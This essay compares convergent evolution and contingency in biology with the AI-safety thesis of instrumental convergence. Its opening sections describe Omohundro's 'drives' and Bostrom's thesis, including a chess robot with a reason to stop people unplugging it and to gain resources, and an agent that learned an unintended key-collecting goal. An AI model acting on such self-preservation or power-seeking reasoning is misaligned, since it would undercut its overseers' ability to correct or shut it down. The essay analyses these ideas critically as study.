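# Convergent evolution, historical contingency and the prediction of convergent instrumental goals

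## What are convergent evolution, contingency and convergent instrumental goals?

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar features in separate lines of descent. Birds and bats both fly, for instance, although their last common ancestor did not. Biologists have long disputed what such cases show. Some expect that evolution would reach much the same results if it ran again, while others think that small accidents of history would lead to different ones. This dependence on accidents is called historical contingency. Theorists of artificial intelligence make a similar-sounding claim, that AI systems with very different aims would adopt many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. They call this instrumental convergence, and one of the main arguments for expecting danger from advanced AI depends on it.

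### Chance, selection and the adaptive landscape

Evolution needs variation, which comes from mutation (random changes to DNA) and recombination (the shuffling of existing variants into new combinations). Two further processes determine which variants last. Natural selection is the systematic tendency of some genotypes (genetic make-ups) to survive and reproduce better than others in a given environment. Genetic drift is change by chance, as when the few carriers of a useful variant happen to die before they breed. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of the evidence on repeatability, counts selection as the only deterministic process of the four, in the weak sense that it makes some outcomes more likely but none certain. Drift can eliminate a beneficial mutation even from a large population, because at first so few individuals carry it. It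 can also spread a harmful mutation through an entire small population.

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over an adaptive landscape. Each point on the landscape is a genotype, its height is that genotype's fitness, and genotypes a single mutation apart are next to each other. Selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it. On a smooth landscape with one peak, every population eventually ends up in the same place, wherever it began. On a rugged landscape with several peaks, the starting point and the order in which mutations turn up can decide which peak a population climbs. The ruggedness comes from epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present, so a change that helps in one genetic setting may do harm in another. The landscape metaphor has known faults. Real genotypes vary in far more dimensions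 than any map can show, a change of environment can turn a hill into a valley, and the metaphor leaves out how a body develops from its genes. It remains useful for explaining why the same selection pressure can lead to one result or to several.

### Convergence

Whether two results count as "the same" depends on how finely one describes them. A bird's wing is a feathered forelimb and a bat's is a membrane stretched over long fingers, so the two animals converge in using their forelimbs to fly, but not in how the wing is built. The woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur, are a harder case. Both live by finding grubs in dead wood and digging them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye its fingers, structures the other lacks. Blount and colleagues count this as a failure to converge because the anatomy differs. Someone who asked only whether both lineages had evolved a way to get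 grubs out of wood would count it as convergence. A figure for repeatability (the probability that separate runs of a process give the same outcome) therefore means little unless its author states the level of description, which can range from overall success through function and gene to the exact mutation.

Many biologists also distinguish convergent from parallel evolution. They call it parallel when lineages that start out alike evolve the same adaptation, and convergent when the lineages had already grown far apart. But nobody has a good rule for how far apart they must be. Blount and colleagues find the line unclear in nature and sometimes even in long-running experiments, so they follow the biologists Arendt and Reznick in calling every independently derived similarity convergence. This broader definition also suits a comparison with AI, where developers build models from earlier ones,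 so models are related to varying degrees.

Its drawback is that one word now covers cases that differ greatly in their strength as evidence. Close relatives share genes and developmental pathways, and Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution often repeats itself among them, but less so as histories diverge. Some convergence may be conditional, meaning it happens only among lineages that already share some enabling feature. If ten such lineages have the same adaptation, it has ten independent origins, since none inherited it from another, but these cases provide little evidence about lineages without the enabling feature.

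### Contingency

The opposing idea, contingency, owes its place in biology largely to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked in 1989 what would happen if one could replay the tape of life. Gould never formally defined contingency, and later writers have found two meanings in his work. The first is unpredictability from identical starts, where two copies of one population in identical environments evolve differently because different mutations happen to arise in them. The second is causal dependence on earlier events, where the outcome would have been different if something earlier had gone differently. The philosopher John Beatty, whose work Blount and colleagues draw on, found both meanings in Gould's descriptions of the replay, one of which starts from exactly the same conditions and another from slightly altered ones. Beatty calls an outcome contingent when it depends on a history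 that did not have to happen, a definition that covers both meanings.

The two meanings call for different tests. If a population on a rugged landscape climbs the same peak in all of a hundred runs, that is strong evidence against unpredictability from that start, but a population that began a few mutations away might have climbed another peak just as reliably. Replay experiments, in which researchers run evolution several times and compare the results, can use identical or altered starts, and agreement among runs from identical starts does not guarantee agreement among runs from altered ones. Researchers have the same choice when they train an AI system. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the system's initial settings and the order of its data. Changing the seed gives a new run of the same recipe, whereas changing the data or the method gives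 the system a different history.

### What counts as a goal

An animal's goals are the states that its motivations lead it to seek or avoid, and it has many of them at once. They are more varied than the single goal of leaving descendants, which people sometimes attribute to every animal because selection favours whatever has that effect. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that even an intelligent alien, if it had evolved, would probably have motives related to things like food, temperature, injury, predators and protecting its young. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses this variety to object to much of the literature on AI risk, which tends to describe an agent with a single overriding goal that fixes all the others, unlike biological intelligence.

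Similarly, a trained system may end up with a goal that differs from the measure its developers used to train it. Developers adjust the system over many rounds so that its behaviour scores better on that measure, but the system may learn to steer towards something else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes how Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent acquired the goal of collecting keys as well as that of opening chests, and where keys were plentiful it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Good results in training could not have revealed this, because an agent that collects keys only to open chests behaves much like one that also has collecting keys as a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the difficulty grows with capability,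 because a capable system with the wrong goals may still behave well if doing so is useful to it. To find a trained system's goal, one has to observe what it steers towards in situations unlike its training, or examine its internal workings.

The third kind of agent exists only on paper. Decision theorists describe an ideal agent by a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome *o*. Each strategy *s* open to the agent leads to outcome *o* with some probability P(*o* | *s*), and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility:

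EU(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) · *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes.

The goal of such an agent is just its ranking of outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the formula limits only how the agent pursues what it wants, not what it can want.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave one reason to expect a real machine to resemble an ideal agent in a talk of March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever improving their position by their own standards, and a rival can make money out of them. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit would behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney adopts the model but doubts arguments of this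 sort. The doubt matters because people care about predictions for trained systems, and the clearest results about convergent goals concern the ideal agent.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with plane tickets. Everybody on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another, and for humans survival is often both.

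Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), made the first well-known list of instrumental goals that almost any advanced AI system would have. He argued that such systems will tend to:

- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and act as rational economic agents;
- protect those utility functions from modification, and their measurements of utility from corruption;
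- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot built only to win at chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. More computing power and money would improve its chess, so it has a reason to acquire those too. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

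Bostrom turned the list into a general thesis. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal for many final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but no one has a drive to do it.

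He also qualified the thesis more than summaries usually show. For example, an agent may change its final goals to win the trust of others, and intelligence is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis at the word "implying" into a claim about usefulness (certain things would help with most goals) and a claim about behaviour (many intelligent agents will probably pursue them). The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. An agent with several goals may leave a useful thing alone because pursuing it would set back its other goals.

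### Why anyone compares the two

In both subjects, one can predict a result without predicting the path to it. A biologist may expect some lineage to evolve flight without being able to name the lineage or the mutations, and Bostrom says that one can similarly predict which instrumental values an agent will pursue but not the specific actions it will take. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) links the two subjects explicitly. The paper proves a theorem about when keeping one's options open is the best policy for most goals. Its review of related work mentions the repeated evolution of flight as an earlier case of convergence, alongside an example from economics and the edge detectors that computer-vision networks reliably learn, but the proof uses nothing from biology. Omohundro went further in his talk and described a mechanism common to both subjects.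 He argued that competing species exploit each other's irrational behaviour and selection then tends to remove it, so evolution pushes animals towards rationality much as markets push firms. He added that evolution corrects only the flaws that some competitor is exploiting at the time, whereas a machine that examined its own design could look for all of them.

How much the comparison can support depends on what one wants to predict about an optimiser, meaning any system or process that steers towards outcomes that score well on some measure. The easiest prediction is that it will succeed. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the example of a chess program far stronger than its human opponent. The opponent cannot predict the program's next move but can be very confident about who will win. Predicting the winner requires no theory of subgoals, but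 it does require knowing the optimiser's goal, which is obvious in chess.

Predicting subgoals is harder, and this is the purpose of the instrumental convergence thesis. The observer does not know the agent's final goal and tries to identify means that the agent would need for nearly any goal. Arbital requires these means to be better than the alternatives, not just useful. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one, so an observer should not predict that the traveller will buy the first. Broad descriptions such as "acquire resources" pass this test more easily than narrow ones, but they are less informative about what the agent will do. Tarsney also finds that in many situations no one can rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without already knowing something about its final goals, so the thesis yields no prediction in those situations.

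Convergence among means does not show what an optimiser's final goals are. Bostrom pairs his convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If that is right, an observer needs other evidence of a system's final goals. Bostrom suggests looking at the intentions of competent designers or, if developers copied the system from a human mind, at the goals it may have inherited from that mind. The repeated evolution of wings is relevant to predicting means, because wings serve many ways of life, but it doesn't help predict what a flying animal wants.

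However, natural selection has turned some means into ends for humans. Arbital notes that an ideal agent would value information only for its use, whereas people have a separate drive of curiosity and will learn things they have no use for. If training also turns means into ends for AI systems, a correct forecast of their subgoals would also be a partial forecast of their final goals.

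## What did Gould and Conway Morris disagree about?

Gould argued that if evolution ran again from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, it would almost certainly produce nothing like a human being. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose descriptions of Cambrian fossils supplied much of Gould's evidence, came to believe that something like a human being probably would evolve. Both accepted that selection is powerful and that accidents happen, but they disagreed about how many different outcomes selection allows. Part of the disagreement arose because they described those outcomes at different levels of detail.

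### Gould's argument from the Burgess Shale

Gould (1989), in *Wonderful Life*, drew his evidence from the Burgess Shale, a deposit in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from the Cambrian. They lived soon after the Cambrian explosion, the geologically brief period when animals with hard parts first appear in the fossil record. Charles Walcott, who discovered the deposit in 1909, assigned its animals to modern groups. In the 1970s Harry Whittington and two of his students, Derek Briggs and Conway Morris, re-examined the fossils and found that many did not fit those groups. Gould counted at least twenty unique designs of arthropod (the phylum, or major animal group, that includes insects, spiders and crabs), besides early members of the four main arthropod groups. Eight more animals, including *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a nozzle at the front, seemed to belong to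 no known phylum, and Gould expected that number to roughly double as the work continued.

Gould distinguished diversity, the number of species, from disparity, the number of different body plans. Modern oceans contain many more species than the Burgess seas did, but in his view those species are variations on a few surviving body plans. He argued that disparity peaked almost at the start and that extinction then removed most of the body plans.

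Gould saw that this pattern alone proved nothing about contingency, because the losers might simply have been badly built. So he argued that nobody watching the Cambrian sea could have picked the survivors. A biologist who says that the winners were better designed cannot use their survival as evidence, because survival is what the claim is supposed to explain. The biologist has to identify the advantage from the anatomy, without knowing which lines survived. *Anomalocaris*, the largest predator of its time, had a circular jaw that probably could not close completely. One could blame its extinction on the jaw, but Gould pointed out that one could have credited the same jaw if the animal had flourished. The successful lines did not stand out either. Collectors had found only about half a dozen specimens of *Sanctacaris*, an early relative of spiders, while the sleek and abundant *Marrella*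 left no descendants. Gould could even quote Conway Morris, who had written in 1985 that a rerun of the Cambrian might have produced a world with wiwaxiids, a group of spiny, scale-covered animals, instead of molluscs.

Gould then imagined replaying the history of life, with ten designs out of a hundred surviving. If they survived because of superior anatomy, the same ten would win every time. If they survived by luck, there would be more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten, each leading to a different living world. One Burgess animal, *Pikaia*, was the earliest known chordate, a member of the phylum that includes all vertebrates. Gould thought its prospects had looked poor, and that if it had died out there would have been no sharks, robins or people. He thought nobody could have predicted such a history at the start, but he did not regard it as random, because every event in it has a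 cause and a historian could explain the result afterwards.

Gould's claim about picking survivors does not establish the conclusion he draws from it. Palaeontologists may be unable to identify the survivors because nothing distinguished them, or because what distinguished them (such as resistance to disease or hardier eggs) left no trace in the rock. Gould conceded that nobody knows for sure that the extinctions were a lottery, and claimed only that there was no evidence of superior design among the survivors.

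### The reclassification of the fossils

Research since 1989 suggests that Gould counted too many distinct body plans. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang showed that *Hallucigenia*, one of the strangest animals, had been reconstructed upside down. Its supposed stilt-like legs were spines on its back, and it was a relative of living velvet worms. Most specialists now place *Opabinia* and *Anomalocaris* on early side branches of the line that led to arthropods, and many place *Wiwaxia* near the molluscs.

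Much of this change came from a different way of classifying animals. Whittington's group had asked whether an animal showed the defining features of a living phylum, while later researchers asked where it branched off the family tree. An animal whose ancestors left the arthropod line before all the standard arthropod features had evolved will lack some of them, but it is still related to the arthropods and doesn't represent a separate body plan. In 1992, Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills also measured disparity directly and found that Cambrian arthropods were about as varied as living ones.

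Gould had considered one version of this objection. Biologists separate the main arthropod groups partly by how body segments are joined into regions, but this feature became stable only after the Cambrian. Someone living at the time would have had no reason to treat it as important, so a count based on it may exaggerate early disparity. Gould found the objection weak because nearly every Burgess arthropod looked like a distinct design by any anatomical criterion.

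Gould's conclusion depends less on his count of distinct designs than his book suggests. It requires that several lineages had different possible futures and that the survivors did not survive because they were better designed. Four survivors can still be chosen from 25 arthropod designs in 12,650 ways, wherever those designs belong on the family tree. The reclassification somewhat weakens his argument, because if the odd animals were cousins of the survivors, any set of winners would have had more in common than Gould supposed, and the alternative worlds might have been less alien. Palaeontologists have also found fish-like animals in older Cambrian rocks in China, so the fate of the vertebrates probably never depended on *Pikaia* alone. Gould had said that other, undiscovered chordates must have existed.

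Gould also had examples that do not depend on the Burgess Shale. Most fish have fins whose thin parallel rays could not support a body on land. Vertebrates could leave the water because one small group of fish, off the main line, happened to evolve a fin with a strong central axis. Mammals spent their first hundred million years as small animals alongside the dinosaurs, and became large only after an extraterrestrial impact wiped the dinosaurs out. In each case, a lineage that later became very important might easily have failed. But Gould also has to assume that no other lineage would have done much the same thing in its place, which Conway Morris denied.

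### Many routes, few destinations

Conway Morris replied in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998). *Cambrian Conflict* (1998), a review in American Scientist, described the book as an assault on Gould's interpretation of the fossils. In another review, *Contingency and Convergence*, Foote asked which features of life's history are practically inevitable, which are highly contingent, and how anyone could tell the difference. Conway Morris gave his full answer in *Life's Solution* (2003).

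That book starts with examples of convergence at every scale from molecules to societies. From these, Conway Morris infers that very few conceivable organisms would work and that selection repeatedly produces those few. *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017) quotes his summary: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." On this view, an extinction changes which lineage evolves a given way of life, and when, but seldom prevents every lineage from doing so. If the strong-finned fish had died out, for example, some other animal would eventually have colonised the land.

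In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, Conway Morris doubted that life begins easily and thought that planets as suitable as Earth might be extremely rare. But he thought that once life began on such a planet, human-like intelligence would probably evolve. Gould held nearly the opposite view. He suspected that the origin of life on Earth was virtually inevitable, given the chemistry of the early oceans and atmosphere, but he was sceptical that human-like intelligence would follow.

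A long list of convergent traits does not alone show that evolution has few possible outcomes, because nobody has compiled the matching list of cases in which lineages met the same problem and did not converge. The palaeontologist George McGhee, in *Convergent Evolution* (2011), argues for such a limit without relying on the number of examples. He maps the forms that geometry allows, works out which of them would function, and then checks which ones organisms have evolved. For instance, a large animal that swims fast has to reduce drag, and only a narrow range of shapes will do that. Sharks, tuna, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs all have such a shape. Unlike a list of cases, McGhee's approach lets him predict that even unrelated lineages should evolve the same form where the physics is the same, and that regions of the map where nothing would work should stay empty however long evolution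 runs.

Gould accepted limits of this kind. He noted that large animals need different shapes from small ones, because volume grows faster than surface area, and he expected animals that move about to have matching left and right sides. He called these laws channels and thought them so broad that they specify at most "bilaterally symmetrical organisms based on repeated parts", not arthropods or vertebrates. The disagreement is about the level of description as much as the facts. Hydrodynamics may determine the outline of a fast swimmer but not whether it has gills or lungs, or whether it lays eggs. Gould acknowledged that the issue was one of scale, and that almost every event he found interesting was at the level of fine detail.

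### Two thought experiments in one

Some of the dispute about replays arises because Gould described two versions, one with an identical start and one with an altered start. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, explains the purpose of the altered start with a marble in a bowl. The marble comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released inside the rim, so its final position carries no trace of where it began. Gould denied that selection works like this. Whales and fish both lack legs, and swimmers are clearly better off without them, but whales descend from four-legged ancestors and still have the remains of a pelvis. The ancestor restricts the variations on which selection can act, so selection cannot erase every trace of the past.

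Beatty notes that such inherited constraints make the future depend on the past, whereas chance mutations, the source of contingency in an identical replay, weaken that dependence. A history can still be contingent in both ways, in which case the earlier state was necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but did not guarantee it.

Only laboratory microbes come close to an exact replay, but researchers can also test dependence on the past with populations that start out different and then face similar conditions. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues found a natural case in the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has a short-legged species that lives on twigs, a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground, and other types suited to other parts of the trees. *Replaying Evolution* reports that a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually the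 other types on its own island, so the same set of types evolved several times rather than each type evolving once and then spreading.

This result counts against both versions of contingency for the traits in question, because the lineages reached the same outcome despite their different histories and the chance involved in mutation. But the lizards were all anoles, so their starting points were not very different, and the study doesn't show what a frog or a mammal would have evolved into on the same twigs.

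Scholars still disagree about whether Gould meant a replay from identical conditions or from slightly altered ones. Blount and colleagues think he mostly imagined small changes at the outset. Beatty, in a later essay also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues for the identical start, citing a passage in which Gould says his key experiment begins with the Burgess animals intact. Beatty adds that the altered version could not answer Gould's question, because deleting *Pikaia* and then running the tape would show what its survival led to, but not whether it survived by luck.

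The choice of replay version also matters for Gould's argument that catastrophes change the rules of survival. He imagines a lungfish that outlives better swimmers when the ponds dry up, because of a feature its ancestors evolved for another use. In Beatty's account of the identical replay, any environmental changes recur at the same times, so the drought returns and the lungfish survives again. The story illustrates dependence on an event that might not have happened, but it gives no reason to expect an exact repeat to end differently.

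The philosopher Eric Desjardins combines the two versions in the idea of path dependence. As Blount and colleagues summarise it, a process is path-dependent when several paths lead from the starting state, several outcomes are possible, and the path taken changes the probability of each outcome. Such a process is sensitive to both its initial conditions and later events, some of which may make an outcome impossible or unavoidable. An outcome can therefore be very improbable at one date and nearly certain at a later one, so anyone who calls it contingent or inevitable has to specify the date they are judging from. Gould's account of human evolution allows for this. He thought the odds against humans were enormous in the Cambrian, but he granted that at some point in the human lineage, circumstances came to favour intelligence at the modern level.

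### Human-like intelligence

Gould was less consistent about intelligence than his reputation suggests. In the preface to *Wonderful Life*, he calls the chance that a replay of evolution would produce anything like human intelligence "vanishingly small". Near the end of the fourth chapter, he is certain only that *Homo sapiens* was an improbable detail. He writes "I simply do not know" about whether self-conscious intelligence in any form was predictable, and adds that Earth has never come close to it a second time. Conway Morris argued that intelligence in general was probable, not that our species was, so his view does not flatly contradict Gould's more cautious statement.

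Gould argued that *Homo sapiens* began as one small African population and was not the culmination of a trend among all early humans. If that population had died out, he saw no reason to think that Neanderthals or *Homo erectus* would have developed abstract thought, because neither had left any representational art. Since then, geneticists have found Neanderthal DNA in many living people, so Neanderthals were not merely the collateral cousins he described, and archaeologists have reported Neanderthal ornaments and, more controversially, cave paintings. Even if another kind of human could have taken over, it would have been a very close relative of ours, so its success would be little evidence of whether intelligence would arise elsewhere on the tree of life.

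The same problem limits the evidence from apes. Chimpanzees make tools and solve problems, but they and humans inherited much of this ability from a shared ancestor, so they hardly count as independent origins. Crows are better evidence for Conway Morris's side. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from plant stems, although their ancestors and ours separated more than 300 million years ago. Crows also weaken one of Gould's arguments. He wrote that dinosaurs had shown no sign of evolving much larger brains and perhaps could not have, and that consciousness would not have evolved on Earth without the impact. But birds descend from dinosaurs, and a crow's brain is about as large for its body as an ape's.

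Octopuses, which are more distant still, also explore, learn and open containers. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Together with the crows, they are good evidence that flexible problem-solving evolves repeatedly.

Sceptics answer that the dispute is about grammatical language and technology that each generation improves and passes on, rather than problem-solving, and no crow or octopus has either. Most octopuses live alone and die within a few years, often before their young hatch, so they have little chance to teach them. Conway Morris treats such animals as evidence of a general tendency that humans have carried further. A follower of Gould can reply that crows and octopuses are well adapted as they are and need not be evolving towards anything else. The human case cannot settle whether humanlike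 intelligence was likely to evolve, because only a species that had evolved it could ask the question. Humans would observe one success on their own planet whether the odds were good or very low.

### Positions in between

If contingency were as strong as Gould thought, biologists could explain evolutionary outcomes but never predict the details that interested him. *Replaying Evolution* suggests that if contingency were negligible, biologists might one day calculate outcomes from starting conditions, as physicists do, and even predict what lives on other planets from the conditions there. Few biologists expect either extreme.

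In *Improbable Destinies* (2017), Losos accepts that his lizards converged, but he also describes animals that evolved only once, such as the platypus, which has no counterpart elsewhere even though streams with food at the bottom are common around the world. He counts humans among these single cases. Losos's view implies that convergence is less likely between more distantly related species, which neither Gould's nor Conway Morris's view predicts. McGhee's argument implies that relatedness should matter little wherever physics allows only one workable form. The views of Losos and McGhee could be tested against each other on distantly related animals that face the same mechanical problem.

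In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that convergence counts against Gould only when it does not depend on developmental machinery the lineages inherited in common. He argues that many well-known cases fail this standard. Gould could accept them all, because the shared machinery may itself have been an accident, and without it evolution might have produced none of these repeats. Powell keeps one example that matters for the dispute over intelligence. He argues that arthropods, vertebrates and the group that includes octopuses separately evolved active bodies, senses that form images, and brains that can combine information from those senses into a picture of the surrounding world.

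Powell therefore expects minds of this basic kind to evolve repeatedly wherever complex animals do, on Earth or elsewhere, but he thinks the cumulative culture behind human technology resulted from an unusual history. A planet with many animals that perceive and solve problems but none that develop technology would fit his view well. It would count against Conway Morris's view if the planet had been as hospitable as Earth for as long.

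## How much do eyes, flight and other repeated adaptations prove?

Eyes and wings are the usual examples of convergence, and Conway Morris relied heavily on cases like them. But the number of times a trait evolved is weak evidence of repeatability unless we also know how independent those origins were and how many lineages could have evolved the trait but didn't.

### How many times have eyes evolved?

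In 1977 the zoologists Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr surveyed light-sensing organs across animals and concluded that photoreceptors had evolved more or less from scratch at least 40 times, and perhaps as many as 65. *The new biology*, a review of changes in evolutionary theory since the mid-twentieth century, treats their count as typical of a period when biologists emphasised selection over ancestry.

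In the 1990s, geneticists undermined the count of independently evolved eyes. They already knew that very different animals see with opsins, a family of proteins that change shape when light strikes the pigment they hold. They then found that damage to versions of a single gene, called *Pax6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in fruit flies, causes similar eye defects in flies, mice and humans. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse gene in parts of fruit-fly larvae that normally become legs, wings or antennae, and the flies grew extra eyes there. These were fly eyes, with many small lenses, so the mouse gene could start eye development in a fly but did not determine the type of eye.

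Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that lineages build separately evolved structures with genes they inherited from a common ancestor. How many times the eye evolved therefore depends on which part of it one counts. An octopus and a human both have a camera eye, in which a single lens throws an image onto a retina. Their common ancestor already had opsins and a version of *Pax6*, which evolved once, but it almost certainly had no camera eye, so the two lineages evolved that separately. Vertebrates built their lenses from proteins that protect cells from heat and other stress, while octopuses and squid adapted a detoxifying enzyme. Nerve fibres cross the front of the human retina and leave through a blind spot, whereas those of an octopus leave from the back.

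Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, describes the whole history of eyes as repeated duplication and reuse of genetic modules. Many light-sensing systems share components, but clear cases of one whole organ descending from another are rare. He suggests that eyes look alike because good vision requires the same additions in the same order. An efficient light-sensitive pigment comes first, then a dark screen so that the animal can tell where light comes from, then folded membranes that hold more pigment and catch more light, and finally a lens or something similar to focus it. Each addition makes a new task possible, and the later ones are of little use without the earlier ones.

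Powell's objection that lineages may converge because they inherited the same machinery therefore has some force for eyes. The camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are good evidence that animals with opsins and the associated genes will often evolve image-forming eyes, but much weaker evidence about life that never had opsins.

*Some Insights into the Inventiveness of Dinoflagellates* describes a single-celled member of the plankton with an elaborate structure resembling part of an animal's camera eye. The structure has a lens and a retina-like layer, and the layer probably derives from another organism that an ancestor of the cell absorbed. Because *Pax6* belongs to an animal gene family, the structure's origin is far more independent than that of any eye within the animals. But the cell has no brain, and nobody has shown that it uses an image. The structure is evidence that evolution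 can produce the same optics from a very different starting point, but it doesn't show that evolution will produce sight.

### How quickly could an eye evolve?

Eyes could hardly have evolved many times if each had taken most of the history of animal life. In 1994 Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long an eye would take to evolve. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They changed a length, width or protein density by 1% at a time and kept only the changes that improved the calculated sharpness of the image. The patch sank into a cup, the opening of the cup narrowed, and a lens formed in the opening.

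The whole sequence took 1,829 steps. Compounded, that is 1.01 multiplied by itself 1,829 times, or a change of about 80 million-fold. To turn steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger made deliberately cautious assumptions. They set heritability (the share of variation that offspring inherit) at 0.5, the intensity of selection at 0.01, and the variation among individuals at 1% of the average. The average then changes by 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%, in each generation. The number of generations *n* follows from

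1.00005ⁿ ≈ 80 million, so *n* ≈ 364,000.

For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than 400,000 years. If selection were ten times weaker, the figure would be about 3.6 million years, still short compared with the more than 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work, often called a simulation, was a theoretical model. No population evolved in it and no mutations arose at random. Nilsson and Pelger chose the route, and assumed that useful variation was always available and that a sharper image always helped. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a tool for varying the assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate, but it notes that the model may be limited because it deals only with the eye's geometry; a sharper image is useless to an animal whose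 nervous system cannot process it.

The model removes lack of time as an objection, but it doesn't give the probability that a lineage with a light-sensitive patch will evolve a camera eye. If anything, it makes it more puzzling that some lineages haven't. The nautilus, a relative of the octopus, has a pinhole eye with no lens, although its lineage has had hundreds of millions of years to evolve one. Perhaps a slow scavenger in dim water gains too little from a sharper image, or perhaps the intermediate stages would make its sight worse.

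### Is flight one solution or four?

Powered flight, in which an animal flaps to stay up instead of only gliding, has evolved four times.

| Group | Oldest known fliers | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | about 325 million years ago | Thin outgrowths of the outer skeleton, separate from the walking legs |
| Pterosaurs | about 220 million years ago | Forelimb, with a membrane stretched mainly from one very long finger |
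| Birds | about 150 million years ago | Forelimb with reduced fingers, carrying feathers |
| Bats | about 52 million years ago | Forelimb, with a membrane stretched over several long fingers |

These animals also fly differently. Many insects depend on a vortex that stays attached to the front edge of the wing, which lets them beat the wing at angles where an aeroplane's would stall. Large soaring birds can hold their wings almost still in a steady flow of air, while bats change the curve of their flexible wing membranes during each stroke. Blount and colleagues ask whether birds, bats and insects show convergent adaptations or divergent ways of performing the same task, and conclude that any line between the two is at some level arbitrary.

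The number of solutions to flight depends on how broadly we define a solution. If it is any flapping surface that pushes air downwards, there is one. If we count anatomically different wings, there are four, found in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. One could also reasonably count two, because the three vertebrate groups all modified a forelimb whose basic bones they had inherited from the same ancestor. Their convergence on the forelimb depended on already having that limb, which insects show is not necessary for flight.

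Even the general solution, flapping wings, may depend partly on what animals are made of. Aeroplanes get lift from a fixed wing and thrust from an engine, an arrangement that no animal has evolved. Physics rules out many designs, but the fact that flapping flight evolved four times does not show that it is the only design that works.

It is also unclear how many lineages could have evolved flight but did not. Gliding has arisen in several groups of mammals and in lizards, frogs and snakes, but none of the living gliders has evolved powered flight. Whether they count as lineages that could have done so depends on whether gliding leads naturally to flapping, which biologists dispute.

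### The missing denominator

According to Blount and colleagues, sabre teeth (long stabbing canines) evolved at least five times: three or more times in the Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs), once among the creodonts (an extinct group of predatory mammals), and once among South American marsupials. But biologists notice convergence after it has happened, and rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the trait.

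Suppose only six lineages ever faced conditions that favoured sabre teeth, and five of them evolved the teeth. That is a rate of 83%, and one would expect a seventh lineage to evolve them too. Now suppose 500 lineages faced those conditions and the same five evolved the teeth. Their fossils could look identical to those in the first case, but the rate would be 1%, and one would expect another lineage not to evolve them. If each lineage is a separate trial with the same odds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100% in the first case and from about 0.3% to 2.3% in the second, so the difference remains large even after allowing for sampling error.

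Even if each lineage has a low chance of evolving a trait, it can be almost certain that at least one will. With 500 lineages and a 1% chance for each, the probability of at least one origin is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With six lineages at the same odds, it is about 6%. Conway Morris was mostly interested in whether some lineage would evolve a given way of life, so a low rate per lineage weakens his case less than it might seem, but it is a serious problem for predicting what a particular lineage will do.

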